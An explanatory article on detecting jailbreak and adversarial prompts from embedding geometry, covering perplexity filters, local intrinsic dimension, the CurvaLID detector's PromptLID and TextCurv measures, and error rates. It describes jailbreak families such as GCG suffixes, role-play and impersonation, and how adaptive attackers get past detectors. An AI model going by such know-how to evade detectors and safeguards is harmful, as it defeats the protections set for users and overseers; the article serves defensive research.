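# Detecting adversarial prompts from the geometry of their embeddings, and attackers who adapt to the detector

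## Adversarial prompts, embeddings and detectors

A large language model is a program that takes a text, the prompt, and produces a reply piece by piece. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with fraud or weapons. An adversarial prompt is one written or computed to make a model do something its developer trained or instructed it not to do. One countermeasure is a detector, a separate test that labels each prompt benign or adversarial, usually before the model answers. Some detectors judge the wording of a prompt. Geometric detectors instead turn the prompt into points in a space with many dimensions and measure, for instance, how far those points are from the points of ordinary prompts, or how sharply a line through them bends.

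### Jailbreaks, computed and fluent

Most of this research concerns jailbreaks, the adversarial prompts that get a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. The US standards institute NIST (2025) classes them as direct attacks, because the attacker is the person typing the prompt. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in an email or web page that the model will read on someone else's behalf.

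Jailbreaks come in two broad kinds. Computed attacks come from a search in which a program repeatedly changes a prompt's text and keeps the changes that bring the model closer to complying. The best-known method, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), adds a string of tokens to the end of a request. Tokens are the words and word fragments in which a model reads text. A GCG string usually looks like gibberish.

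Fluent attacks read as normal prose. The attacker may ask the model to play a character, claim special authority, or argue and flatter. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, sorted such techniques into seven families, including impersonation, persuasion and privilege escalation, after 48 students attacked an Italian-English model in two-hour sessions. The 1,364 conversations they collected average almost three adversarial prompts each, so an attacker can spread the intent of a fluent attack over several messages. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, define what they call a semantic jailbreak more strictly. The text must be about as predictable as ordinary writing, and removing any one short stretch of it must not stop the attack from working.

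An automated attack can still read as prose, though, because in some of these attacks a second language model writes the prompts. Pratap and colleagues classify one such method, PAIR, as a token-level attack alongside GCG, while NIST puts attacks by an attacker model in a separate category. A detector has only the text to work with, however it was produced.

The oddness of GCG strings suggested an early defence, the perplexity filter. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a prompt of *n* tokens it is

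$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token after seeing the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. According to a measurement that Pratap and colleagues cite, nearly 90% of GCG strings score above 1,000. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) describes a filter that caught every prompt from such a search, but it also flagged about one in ten ordinary prompts.

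Fluent attacks lack the signal that the filter detects. In the audit by Pratap and colleagues, it flagged none of 3,000 records of semantic jailbreaks. Those records come from only 100 prompts, so there are far fewer than 3,000 independent texts, but a result of zero leaves little doubt that the filter misses the attacks in this corpus.

Trained text classifiers are the other familiar tool. Llama Guard, for example, is a language model trained on labelled examples to recognise unsafe content. Such a classifier can respond to meaning, which perplexity ignores, but it depends on its labels. Giarrusso and colleagues object that many of these systems sort prompts by type of harm rather than by attack technique, so they have little to detect in the early, innocent-looking turns of a long conversation. Geometric detectors are meant to use a signal that depends on neither strange wording nor a list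 of forbidden subjects.

### How a prompt becomes a set of points

An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that a model uses to represent a word, a token or a whole prompt. Training tends to give similar vectors to texts with similar uses. Embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, each of which acts as a coordinate.

One of the two places a detector can get its vectors is a separate encoder, a model used only to compute them. CurvaLID (Yung, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a detector based on dimension and curvature, works this way, using public models such as RoBERTa and BERT. Because the encoder is separate, the same detector can protect any language model, including one whose internals are secret. However, the encoder's vectors contain no information about how the protected model itself processes the prompt.

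A detector can instead read the protected model's hidden states. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, often several dozen, and at each layer it holds one vector for each token. Each layer updates these vectors based on the surrounding text. Many detectors keep only the last token's vector, because in a model that reads from left to right, only that vector can draw on the entire prompt. The detector's operator needs access to the model's internals and must choose which layer to read.

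A detector's accuracy depends on which layer it uses. *NeuroBreak* (2025) trained a linear classifier on the hidden states of each layer to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Accuracy was lowest in the shallow layers, at 76%, and reached 93% in later ones. The 3,600 training prompts and 400 validation prompts came from the same dataset, so these figures are better evidence of where that model encodes the difference than of how well a detector would handle a new kind of attack.

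### Distance, angle and neighbourhood

A two-dimensional example shows what the measurements mean. Suppose an encoder places four benign prompts at (4, 3), (3, 4), (5, 4) and (4, 5), and a new prompt at (8, 6).

Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between two points. It is about 1.4 from (4, 3) to (3, 4) and 5 from (4, 3) to the new prompt, so the new prompt is an outlier by this measure.

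For the angle, draw an arrow from the origin to each point and compare directions. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the arrows:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Here *u* · *v* is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and the bars denote an arrow's length. The arrow to (8, 6) points in the same direction as the arrow to (4, 3) and is twice as long, so the cosine is 1 and the angle is zero. The cosine between (4, 3) and (3, 4) is 0.96, which corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees. The new prompt is therefore closer in angle to (4, 3) than any of the benign prompts are, and a detector that used only angles would not flag it.

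A neighbourhood is the set of reference points nearest to a given point. The three benign prompts nearest to (4, 3) lie at an average distance of 1.6, compared with 4.2 for the new prompt. Besides distance, a detector can use whether the neighbours are benign or known harmful prompts, or how their number grows as the neighbourhood widens. These measures all depend on the reference set. If someone added twenty harmless prompts around (8, 6), the new prompt would no longer look isolated, even though it had not changed.

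### The hypothesis behind geometric detectors

All these detectors assume that attack prompts occupy unusual places in representation space or follow unusual paths through it. Yung and colleagues' reason for expecting this is that attacks push embeddings into regions that models seldom encounter and handle poorly. NIST distinguishes attacks that exploit mismatched generalisation, where the input lies outside the range of the model's safety training (a request in code, say), from attacks that exploit competing objectives, where the model's tendency to follow instructions conflicts with its tendency to refuse. The assumption suits the first kind better, because a coded request is almost by definition unusual. A role-play prompt can consist of common sentences, so it is less clear why its embedding would be unusual.

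Some evidence suggests that successful jailbreaks occupy a distinct place among a model's hidden states. In *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) studied models that take images as well as text. They sorted openly harmful requests by whether the model had refused or complied, took the last token's hidden state, and measured its cosine distance (one minus the cosine) from the average position of the successful jailbreaks. The successful jailbreaks clustered tightly around that average, while refused requests and benign prompts were much farther away. This is good evidence that the groups can be told apart in those models, but weaker evidence that a detector would recognise an attack from a family that contributed nothing to the average.

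The separation is less clear in text-only models. In *TERM*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) plotted the hidden states of seven jailbreak families in Llama-3.1-8B alongside several sets of benign prompts. The families lay in different regions, and some overlapped with benign prompts, including harmless questions that sound dangerous. The plots reduce thousands of coordinates to three, so groups that overlap in them may be separate in the full space. Still, the plots show no sign of a single "jailbreak region" that a detector could flag.

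Papers disagree about the path jailbreak prompts take through a model's layers. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, describe jailbreaks that start among harmful requests in the early layers and drift towards benign prompts in later ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) reports the opposite, with jailbreaks between the harmless and harmful groups at layer 5 and fully inside the harmful group by layer 15. Different models, attacks or definitions of the groups might explain the conflict. A detector could work in either case if it learned what benign paths look like and flagged departures from them, but not if it assumed that jailbreaks move in a particular direction.

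### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Whatever a detector measures, it usually boils the result down to one number per prompt, a score that should be higher for attacks. A threshold turns the score into a decision: the detector flags every prompt above it and passes the rest. Suppose a detector faces 500 adversarial and 500 benign prompts, with these (invented) results:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
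|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial prompts | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Benign prompts | 25 | 475 | 500 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of adversarial prompts that the detector flags, here 450 out of 500, or 90%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign prompts that it flags, here 25 out of 500, or 5%. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so a TPR is hard to interpret without the corresponding FPR. Researchers therefore often fix the FPR in advance. For example, Zhang and colleagues set the threshold of each existing detector they attacked so that it flagged 5% of a calibration set of 200 benign prompts. Because this threshold depends on only ten flagged prompts, it is rather imprecise, and the rate on new benign prompts from the same source could easily be 3% or 8%.

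Both rates also don't reflect how rare attacks are. Test sets tend to be half attacks, as in the table. If a service receives 100,000 prompts, of which 100 are attacks, the same detector catches 90 of them and raises 4,995 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in fifty is real.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. The curve plots TPR against FPR for all possible thresholds, and the area under it is the probability that the detector gives a random adversarial prompt a higher score than a random benign one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, if three attacks score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and three benign prompts score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the attack scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. AUROC is useful for comparing detectors, but it gives weight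 to thresholds that no one would use in practice, so two detectors with equal AUROC can catch very different shares of attacks at an FPR of 5%.

To succeed, an adversarial prompt must get past the detector and also work on the model. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that draw out the forbidden behaviour, whether or not the detector flags them. Zhang and colleagues combine it with the detector's true positive rate (TPR), the share of attacks it catches, in an evasion success rate, eASR = ASR × (1 − TPR). With an ASR of 80% and a TPR of 90%, the eASR is 8%. The formula is exact only if the detector catches working and failed attacks equally often. It overstates the danger if the detector catches working attacks more often than failed ones, and understates it if the detector catches them less often.

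### Who is attacking, and with what knowledge

All these figures depend on where the attack prompts came from. A static test uses prompts produced without regard to the detector, typically from a public collection. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows about the detector and looks for a prompt that both succeeds against the model and gets past the detector. This gives the attacker a considerable advantage.

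Attackers also differ in how much access they have. A white-box attacker has full access to the model and the detector, including their internal numbers. A black-box attacker can only send prompts and observe the answers. A grey-box attacker has a level of access between these two. NIST treats adaptive attacks as a case of white-box attack, but an attacker can adapt to a defence without white-box access. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, a Google DeepMind report, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested defences with adaptive attacks in which the attacker sees only the model's outputs and, at most, their probabilities. Access can also differ between the parts of one system. If a detector relies on a public encoder, an attacker can download and study that encoder even when the protected model is secret.

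Static tests are still useful, mainly for ruling detectors out. Pratap and colleagues chose prompts already in public circulation because a defence that fails against those can't be expected to withstand harder ones. Passing a static test is much weaker evidence that a detector works than failing is that it doesn't. Shi and colleagues found that small, subtle changes to an attack could defeat many defences that had done well on their fixed set of prompts.

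## Measuring the local dimension around a prompt

One of CurvaLID's two measurements uses local intrinsic dimension (LID), which describes how quickly the number of neighbouring points grows with distance in the immediate surroundings of a single point, here a prompt. If points are spread evenly along a line, doubling the distance from one of them takes in twice as many points. If they fill a flat sheet, it takes in four times as many, and if they fill a solid, eight times as many. This growth rate gives the number of dimensions in which the points spread, even if each point is a list of several hundred numbers.

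### From growth to dimension

Let *F*(*r*) be the probability that a randomly drawn data point lies within distance *r* of the point of interest, and let *F*′(*r*) be the rate at which that probability rises with *r*. Then

$$\text{LID} = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{r \, F'(r)}{F(r)}$$

The ratio compares proportional changes. If a radius 1% larger takes in 3% more of the data, the ratio is about 3. When *F* grows as a power of the distance, *F*(*r*) = *c r*^*d*, the ratio is exactly that power:

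$$\frac{r \cdot c\,d\,r^{d-1}}{c\,r^{d}} = d$$

The constant *c*, which depends on how crowded the neighbourhood is, cancels out, so a crowded neighbourhood and a sparse one have the same LID if the number of neighbours grows with distance in the same way. LID can also separate points that distance and density can't. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of two points that have the same number of neighbours (50), the same average distance to them (0.19) and the same score on a standard density measure, but estimated LIDs of 1.53 and 4.36.

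Real data seldom follow a power law exactly, so LID is rarely a whole number, but the power law is still a reasonable model at short range. *Estimating Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Amsaleg, Chelly and colleagues, 2015) justifies this model with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small values. The distances from a point to its nearest neighbours are unusually small, and under fairly general conditions their distribution approaches a power law whose exponent is the LID.

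### Estimating the dimension from a few distances

A detector's operator doesn't know *F* and has only the distances from a prompt to a finite set of reference points. Suppose that the distances up to some limit *w* follow (*r*/*w*)^*d*. Their mean is then

$$m = \int_0^w r \cdot \frac{d\,r^{d-1}}{w^{d}}\,dr = \frac{w\,d}{d+1}$$

and solving for *d* gives

$$d = \frac{m}{w-m}$$

Statisticians call this the method of moments: they take the average that the model predicts, set it equal to the average in the data and solve for the unknown. In CurvaLID's algorithm, *w* is the distance to the farthest of the chosen neighbours and *m* is the mean distance to the others. Here are two invented examples with five neighbours each:

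| Distances to the five nearest neighbours | *m* (first four) | *w* − *m* | Estimated dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.8, 0.9, 0.95, 0.98, 1.0 | 0.9075 | 0.0925 | about 9.8 |

In the first example, the number of neighbours grows steadily with the radius, as it would along a line. In the second, no neighbours appear until the radius reaches 0.8, and then all five appear almost at once. This is typical of a space with many dimensions, where most of a ball's volume lies near its surface. In ten dimensions, a ball with 80% of the radius contains only about 11% of the volume (0.8 to the tenth power).

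Both estimates depend only on the relative sizes of the distances. Doubling every distance in the table would double *m* and *w* together, so neither estimate would change.

Ma and colleagues used another estimator, which averages the logarithms of the distances:

$$\widehat{\text{LID}} = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}$$

where *r_i* is the distance to the *i*-th nearest neighbour and *k* is the number of neighbours. It gives about 1.5 and 12.5 for the two examples. The method of moments gives nearly the same figures if the mean includes the fifth distance. With so few neighbours, a small difference in convention can change the result by a quarter or more.

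### What the estimate depends on

Using few neighbours makes the estimate noisy. Amsaleg and colleagues show that its variance is roughly the squared dimension divided by the number of distances, so the typical error is about 45% of the true value with five distances, 22% with twenty and 10% with a hundred. The formula holds for large samples, so the figure for five is only a rough guide. But a large neighbourhood may reach into regions where the data have a different shape, making the estimate less local. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Estimation within Tight Localities* reports that the usual estimators need neighbourhoods of hundreds of points, which is a lot for data that form many small groups. Its method also uses the distances between neighbours and is designed to be stable with as few as 20 of them.

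The distance to those neighbours depends on the reference set. If the operator keeps a random half of the reference prompts and still looks for 20 neighbours, the search radius grows, by about 41% in two dimensions. *On the Use of Bagging for Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Estimation* (Péter, 2026) concludes that the sampling rate and the number of neighbours together determine how local the estimate is. LID estimates from different reference sets are therefore not directly comparable.

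The composition of the reference set can matter even more than its size. For example, five reference points might lie on a straight line, spaced 0.1 apart, with a new point farther along the line, 9 units from the nearest of them. The new point's distances to them are 9.0, 9.1, 9.2, 9.3 and 9.4, which give an estimated dimension of about 37, even though all the points lie on one line. For the reference point at the end of the row, the distances to the other four are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the estimate is 1. Local dimension is defined as a limit as the radius shrinks to zero, but the new point has no neighbours at small radii, so the formula instead measures how far away the group is relative to its width. A high estimate can therefore mean either that a point lies in a region of many dimensions or that it is an outlier.

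The estimate also depends on the representation used to compute distances. The same text can have a low LID in one layer of a network and a high LID in another. The LID of a word relative to the other words in its prompt is also largely unrelated to the LID of the whole prompt relative to other prompts.

### Where the idea came from

Ma and colleagues proposed using LID to detect adversarial images. An attacker has altered these images, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a neural network mislabels them. Ma and colleagues expected them to have a high LID, starting from the common assumption that natural images occupy a thin surface within the space of all possible images. An image may have thousands of pixel values, but realistic images vary in far fewer ways. An attacker can change every pixel, and most combinations of small changes lead off the surface. The altered image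 therefore probably lies close to the surface but not on it, in a region with many more dimensions.

That argument concerns the true LID, which a detector can only estimate from neighbours among normal images. Ma and colleagues argue that an adversarial image's neighbours should come from more than one surface, because if nearly all of them came from the original image's surface, the altered image probably wouldn't have fooled the network. Points from several surfaces together spread in more directions than points from any one of them, so the estimate should rise.

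They tested this on three standard image datasets with five kinds of attack. For each image, they estimated the LID at every layer of the network from the 20 or 30 nearest neighbours in a random batch of 100 normal images, then trained a simple classifier on the estimates. Against the strongest attack, the detector's AUROC was between 0.976 and 0.992, compared with 0.907 to 0.954 for a detector that combined density with the network's uncertainty. The LID detector also did better on the other four attacks, although its AUROC was as low as 0.82 for two of the simpler ones on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Larger batches improved detection. None of these attacks was designed to evade the detector, and a later section covers attacks that were.

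As a control, Ma and colleagues also added random noise to normal images, in the same amount as the adversarial changes. At the network's final layer, the noisy images had about the same LID as the untouched ones, while the adversarial images had a much higher one. So altering an image by that amount was not enough to raise its LID. On CIFAR-10, the groups became distinguishable only in the later layers, and most clearly in the last.

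The effect is less general than these results suggest. In *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) tested adversarial images made for a different network. Such images can still fool the network under test, but LID was ineffective at characterising them. A prompt detector with a separate encoder is in the same position, because the attacker targeted the language model, not the encoder.

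### Averages over tokens and global dimension

Yung and colleagues first tried the obvious way to apply LID to text, which is to treat each token as a point. They computed a vector for every token with RoBERTa, used the other tokens of the same prompt as the reference set, and averaged the LIDs over the prompt. They expected the odd words and word combinations in adversarial prompts to raise the average.

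They used four benign datasets: Orca and AlpacaEval (instructions and questions), MMLU (exam questions) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). The adversarial sets were SAP (attack prompts written with a language model's help), DAN (role-play jailbreaks collected online), GCG, and MathAttack, which alters word problems so that a model gets the answer wrong. The averages, with standard deviations in brackets, were:

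| Dataset | Type | All tokens | Without stop words and punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | Benign | 9.77 (2.52) | 6.08 (1.91) |
| MMLU | Benign | 9.23 (2.86) | 5.64 (1.76) |
| AlpacaEval | Benign | 13.14 (104.58) | 4.07 (2.26) |
| TruthfulQA | Benign | 6.29 (3.40) | 3.93 (0.65) |
| SAP | Adversarial | 12.10 (0.55) | 7.27 (0.46) |
| DAN | Adversarial | 24.52 (244.72) | 7.18 (1.18) |
| MathAttack | Adversarial | 8.98 (1.44) | 4.14 (1.28) |
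| GCG | Adversarial | 8.35 (0.40) | 6.18 (0.41) |

The two types overlap too much for a threshold to separate them. Even GCG prompts have a lower average than ordinary exam questions. DAN has the highest average, but its standard deviation is ten times as large, so a few extreme prompts probably account for most of it. The estimator is prone to such extremes because when a token's neighbours are all at almost the same distance, *w* − *m* is close to zero and the estimate becomes very large.

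Yung and colleagues traced the failure to the nearest neighbours, which in most of the datasets were most often stop words (very common words such as "the", "and" and "to") and punctuation marks. Nearly every English text contains these, so the distances to them give little evidence of whether a prompt is an attack. GCG was a partial exception, with word fragments and stray symbols among its most common neighbours.

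Removing stop words and punctuation eliminated the extreme values, but the scores of the adversarial and benign sets still overlapped. SAP and DAN now scored somewhat higher than the benign sets, but GCG was level with Orca, and MathAttack was level with AlpacaEval. The new neighbours mostly reflected subject matter, such as "mortgage", "contract" and "deed" for MMLU and "apples", "money" and "bought" for MathAttack. A more basic limitation is that an average over tokens ignores word order, which may be what turns harmless words into an attack.

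Yung and colleagues also tried global intrinsic dimension, a single estimate for all of a prompt's token vectors, which avoids averaging. They used an estimator that other researchers had developed to recognise machine-written text. It didn't separate benign from adversarial datasets either, and mostly tracked prompt length. Its correlation with length was 0.92, and still 0.9 after they removed stop words and punctuation. One reason may be that short prompts have few token vectors, and ten points span at most nine dimensions, however varied the words. A detector based on this estimate would mainly flag long prompts. However, the paper's plot compares averages for eight datasets, and if the correlation was calculated from those averages, it may be weaker for individual prompts.

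### PromptLID: one vector for each prompt

PromptLID changes what counts as a point. Each prompt becomes a single vector, and its neighbours are other prompts. Yung and colleagues produce this vector in three steps:

1. RoBERTa turns the prompt into a sequence of word vectors, which the program pads to a standard length and rescales.
2. A small convolutional network, which combines the vectors of a few adjacent words at a time, processes the sequence. The researchers train this network on benign prompts only, to predict which of the four benign datasets a prompt came from.
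3. The program discards the prediction and keeps the 128 numbers in the layer just before it. The distances between these lists of numbers go into the LID estimator.

Stop words can no longer dominate the neighbourhood, because they aren't separate points. Word order can affect the result, because the network processes short runs of words. The training task should also draw the benign prompts into four groups, one per dataset, giving the reference points a simple structure from which an unfamiliar prompt can stand out.

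The average PromptLID was 3.509 for benign prompts and 19.472 for adversarial ones. In a second experiment, Yung and colleagues had GPT-4o reorder the words in each sentence of three sets of persuasive or role-play attacks while keeping the meaning. The averages hardly changed, at 3.546 for benign prompts and 18.223 for the reordered attacks, so the difference doesn't depend on gibberish or on one exact wording. The adversarial values were much more widely spread than the benign ones. But a classifier that used only PromptLID was right about 96% of the time, so the two groups must overlap little in these datasets.

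The reason adversarial prompts score higher is less clear. Yung and colleagues' explanation, that attacks push embeddings into unfamiliar regions, comes from image research, and part of it doesn't transfer well to text. An adversarial image differs from a normal one by tiny changes in thousands of pixel values, whereas a role-play jailbreak isn't a slightly altered copy of anything in the benign sets. The argument about mixed neighbours transfers better, since a prompt that falls between the Orca group and the MMLU group will have neighbours in both.

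A simpler explanation is that the adversarial prompts are outliers. The network learned to arrange prompts from four benign datasets, with no adversarial prompts in its training data, so a prompt from any other source may land far from all four groups. A distant point gets a high dimension estimate whatever the dimension of its surroundings, as in the example of points on a line. This would also explain why PromptLID works even though the attackers targeted a different network. Lu and colleagues found LID ineffective for images in that situation.

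If high PromptLID comes from something specific to attacks, an unusual but harmless prompt, such as a poem or a page of legal text, should score low, but if it comes from unfamiliarity, that prompt should score high too. In the second case, the detector will raise false alarms whenever users do something that the four datasets don't cover. The reported averages fit both explanations. For images, the randomly altered pictures helped to distinguish between the two. The nearest equivalent in Yung and colleagues' experiments is a set of benign prompts with one misspelt word per sentence, a much milder change than rewriting a request as a jailbreak. Their tests on benign datasets left out of training, which the section on false alarms covers, are more informative.

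### An inconsistency in the formula

The CurvaLID paper gives two versions of the PromptLID formula that don't agree. Its algorithm for estimating LID uses *m*/(*w* − *m*), as in the examples above. Its formal definition reads

$$\text{PromptLID} = -k \cdot \frac{\mu_k}{\mu_k - w^k}$$

where *k* is the number of neighbours, *μ_k* the average distance to them and *w^k* the distance to the *k*-th. Apart from whether the average includes the last neighbour, the definition is the algorithm's formula multiplied by *k*.

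The same expression appears in Amsaleg and colleagues' paper, but the symbols have different meanings. There, *k* is the order of the moment, *μ_k* is the average of the distances after raising each to the power *k*, and *w^k* is *w* raised to the power *k*. The number of neighbours is *n*. With *k* = 1, the expression becomes *m*/(*w* − *m*), so the factor *k* disappears. Amsaleg and colleagues recommend low orders because the variance grows with *k*. In *Class MOMEstimator*, the documentation for a data-mining library's version of the estimator, Schubert gives the same reason for using only the plain average. The CurvaLID definition therefore seems to be the general formula with *k* read as the number of neighbours, but the algorithm has the correct form.

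Taken literally, the definition would give 7.5 instead of 1 for the evenly spaced example and about 63 instead of 9.8 for the other. Those numbers are no longer dimensions. The order of the prompts would stay the same, however, as long as every prompt used the same number of neighbours. If *d* is the algorithm's estimate, the definition gives

$$\frac{k\,(k\,d+1)}{k-1}$$

which always rises with *d*. The AUROC would be identical, and a classifier trained on either version could separate the prompts equally well.

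The reported averages probably come from the algorithm, not the literal definition. The paper doesn't state how many neighbours PromptLID uses, but under the literal definition, the benign average of 3.509 would correspond to a dimension of about 0.36 with five neighbours and 0.12 with twenty. Averages so far below 1 would be strange for varied prompts.

The discrepancy could still cause errors for someone who reimplements the detector. With five neighbours, the literal definition raises the benign average from 3.5 to about 23, which is higher than the reported adversarial average, so a threshold chosen from the published values would flag a typical benign prompt.

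## Measuring how sharply a prompt's path of words turns

PromptLID reduces each prompt to one vector and compares it with other prompts. CurvaLID's other measurement, TextCurv, uses only the prompt being measured. It measures how much the representation changes direction from one word to the next, so it can respond to word order, which an average over separate tokens ignores. Yung and colleagues expect adversarial prompts to score higher because attacks disrupt the normal flow of meaning. They present TextCurv as an extension of geometric curvature to text.

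### The curvature of an ordinary curve

Curvature describes how quickly a curve changes direction. At any point, it equals 1/*R*, where *R* is the radius of the circle that fits the curve most closely there. A road bend with a radius of 50 metres has a curvature of 0.02 per metre, a hairpin with a radius of 5 metres has a curvature of 0.2 per metre, and a straight road has a curvature of zero.

The Whewell equation, named after the nineteenth-century scholar William Whewell, leads to the same number without a circle. It describes a curve by the direction *φ* in which it points after each distance *s* travelled along it. Curvature is then the change of direction per unit of length:

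$$\kappa = \frac{d\varphi}{ds}$$

Going once around a circle of radius *R* turns the direction of travel by 2π radians (360 degrees) over a distance of 2π*R*, so the rate of turning is again 1/*R*.

Moving a curve doesn't change its curvature. Doubling its size halves the curvature, because the same change of direction takes twice the distance.

A prompt provides separate points rather than a smooth curve, so the usual way to measure turning is to join the points with straight lines and measure the angle between each line and the next. This requires at least three points, because two points give only one line.

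### The TextCurv formula

Yung and colleagues take their vectors from the two convolutional layers of the network that produces PromptLID. Each vector in the first layer has 32 numbers and covers three adjacent words, while each in the second has 64 and covers five. Consecutive vectors share most of their words, so the "path of words" is a path of overlapping short phrases.

The calculation is the same for both layers:

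1. For each pair of consecutive vectors *u* and *v*, find the angle *θ* between them in radians.
2. Divide the angle by the sum of the inverse lengths of the two vectors:

$$\text{TextCurv}(u,v) = \frac{\theta}{\dfrac{1}{\|u\|}+\dfrac{1}{\|v\|}}$$

3. Average the results over the prompt.

For example, two perpendicular vectors have an angle of π/2, or about 1.571. If both have length 1, the denominator is 1 + 1 = 2 and TextCurv is 0.785. If both have length 2, the denominator is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and TextCurv is 1.571. A right angle is the largest angle possible in these layers, because they replace negative numbers with zero, and two vectors without negative coordinates can't be more than 90 degrees apart.

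The angle is meant to capture how much the meaning changes from one word to the next. The formula includes the lengths because, in earlier research that Yung and colleagues cite, a word vector's length reflected how much meaning the word carried, and common words tended to have short vectors. A change of direction between two words that carry a lot of meaning should therefore count for more than the same change between "of" and "the". The paper confusingly describes curvature as "inversely proportional to vector norms" (a norm is a vector's length), but TextCurv rises with the norms, which is consistent with this reasoning.

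### Where the analogy breaks down

The paper supports the analogy with a theorem that the angle between two tangent vectors, *u* and *v*, equals the difference between their directions. A tangent vector points along a curve at a given point. The proof takes the plane that contains both vectors and draws one axis along *u* and the other at right angles to it. The direction of *u* is then zero, so the direction of *v* is the angle between them.

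The theorem is correct, but it assumes that the vectors are tangents. Yung and colleagues don't show that word vectors are tangents to any curve. If each word is a point on a path, its vector runs from the origin to that point and gives the word's position. The direction of travel is the difference between one position and the next. Three short paths in two dimensions show how far apart the two measures can be:

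| Points on the path | Turn between the two steps | Average TextCurv |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), (1, 1), (1, 2) | 0° (straight) | 0.37 |
| (1, 0), (1, 1), (2, 1) | 90° | 0.37 |
| (1, 0), (3, 0), (2, 0) | 180° (doubles back) | 0 |

The straight path and the path with a right-angled corner have the same TextCurv. The path that reverses completely has a TextCurv of zero because all three of its points lie in the same direction from the origin. TextCurv also changes if every point moves by the same amount, unlike the curvature of an ordinary curve.

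A more favourable reading is that the word vectors are laid end to end, so that each one is a step on the path instead of a position. The angle between consecutive vectors is then a real change of direction, and the theorem applies. But the distance travelled grows with the lengths of the vectors, so the natural denominator is the sum of the norms (or half of it). For the perpendicular vectors in the example, dividing the angle by this sum gives 0.785 at length 1, the same as TextCurv. Doubling the lengths to 2 halves this value to 0.393, since enlarging a curve lowers its curvature, but it doubles TextCurv to 1.571.

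Yung and colleagues depart from geometry deliberately here. They acknowledge that summing the norms might seem more intuitive, and they reject the straight-line distance between the two vectors because it would ignore semantic weight. They use the inverse norms because curvature is high when a given change of direction happens over a short distance. They want weighty words to produce high curvature, so they assume that the distance between such words is shorter. This assumption is a choice about what should raise the score, and no property of the embeddings implies it.

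Even if one accepts this assumption, it doesn't determine the formula. The derivation first makes the distance proportional to 1/(‖*u*‖ + ‖*v*‖) and then switches to 1/‖*u*‖ + 1/‖*v*‖, which can rank pairs of words differently. Suppose one pair of vectors has lengths 1 and 9, another has lengths 5 and 5, and the angle is the same in both. The first version would give the pairs equal scores, since both sums are 10. The second version, which CurvaLID uses, scores the even pair almost three times as high. A short vector therefore keeps the score low however long its neighbour is.

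### The turning angle in language models

Other researchers measure the bending of word paths in the usual way, from the differences between successive points. Hosseini and Fedorenko (2023), in *Large language models implicitly learn to straighten neural sentence trajectories*, took a model's hidden state *x* for each token in a sentence and calculated each step and the angle between consecutive steps:

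$$v_k = x_{k+1} - x_k, \qquad c_k = \arccos\left(\frac{v_{k+1}\cdot v_k}{\|v_{k+1}\|\,\|v_k\|}\right)$$

They then averaged the angles over the sentence. They call this average curvature, although it is strictly a turning angle because it isn't divided by distance. It therefore doesn't change with the size of the vectors or with a shift of the whole path.

Hosseini and Fedorenko measured the turning angle for 8,408 sentences in GPT2-XL, a language model with 48 layers. The angle fell from the first layer to the middle ones, and for some sentences it rose again towards the last layers. An untrained copy of the model did not show this pattern, so the straightening results from training and not from the architecture alone. It was stronger in larger models. They suggest that a straighter path makes the next word easier to predict, because the model can extend the line it is already on, but their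 experiments don't establish that the straightening causes better prediction. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* provides some more direct evidence. In its experiments, altering the curvature of the path inside a model changed how uncertain the model was about the next word, while changes to the hidden states not aligned with the path had no effect.

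Even in the middle layers, these paths are far from straight. Hosseini and Fedorenko plot sentence averages of around 100 to 130 degrees. A path through unrelated random points in a high-dimensional space would turn by about 120 degrees at each point, because each step away from a point tends to undo part of the step towards it. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) similarly reports that, at the layer used for prediction, the direction of one step hardly carries over to the next. These results make it harder to accept TextCurv's assumption that benign prompts follow a smooth path which attacks disrupt. Ordinary text turns sharply at almost every word, so a detector would have to rely on modest differences between large angles.

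Two findings suggest that a gibberish string from a GCG search should bend more than a normal sentence. Hosseini and Fedorenko found that sentences with less predictable words had larger turning angles in the middle layers, and *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) reports that a newer and larger model, Gemma-2-27B, straightened random text less than natural text. But a perplexity filter already catches GCG strings, and the link between predictability and turning angle is weak, with a correlation of at most about 0.2.

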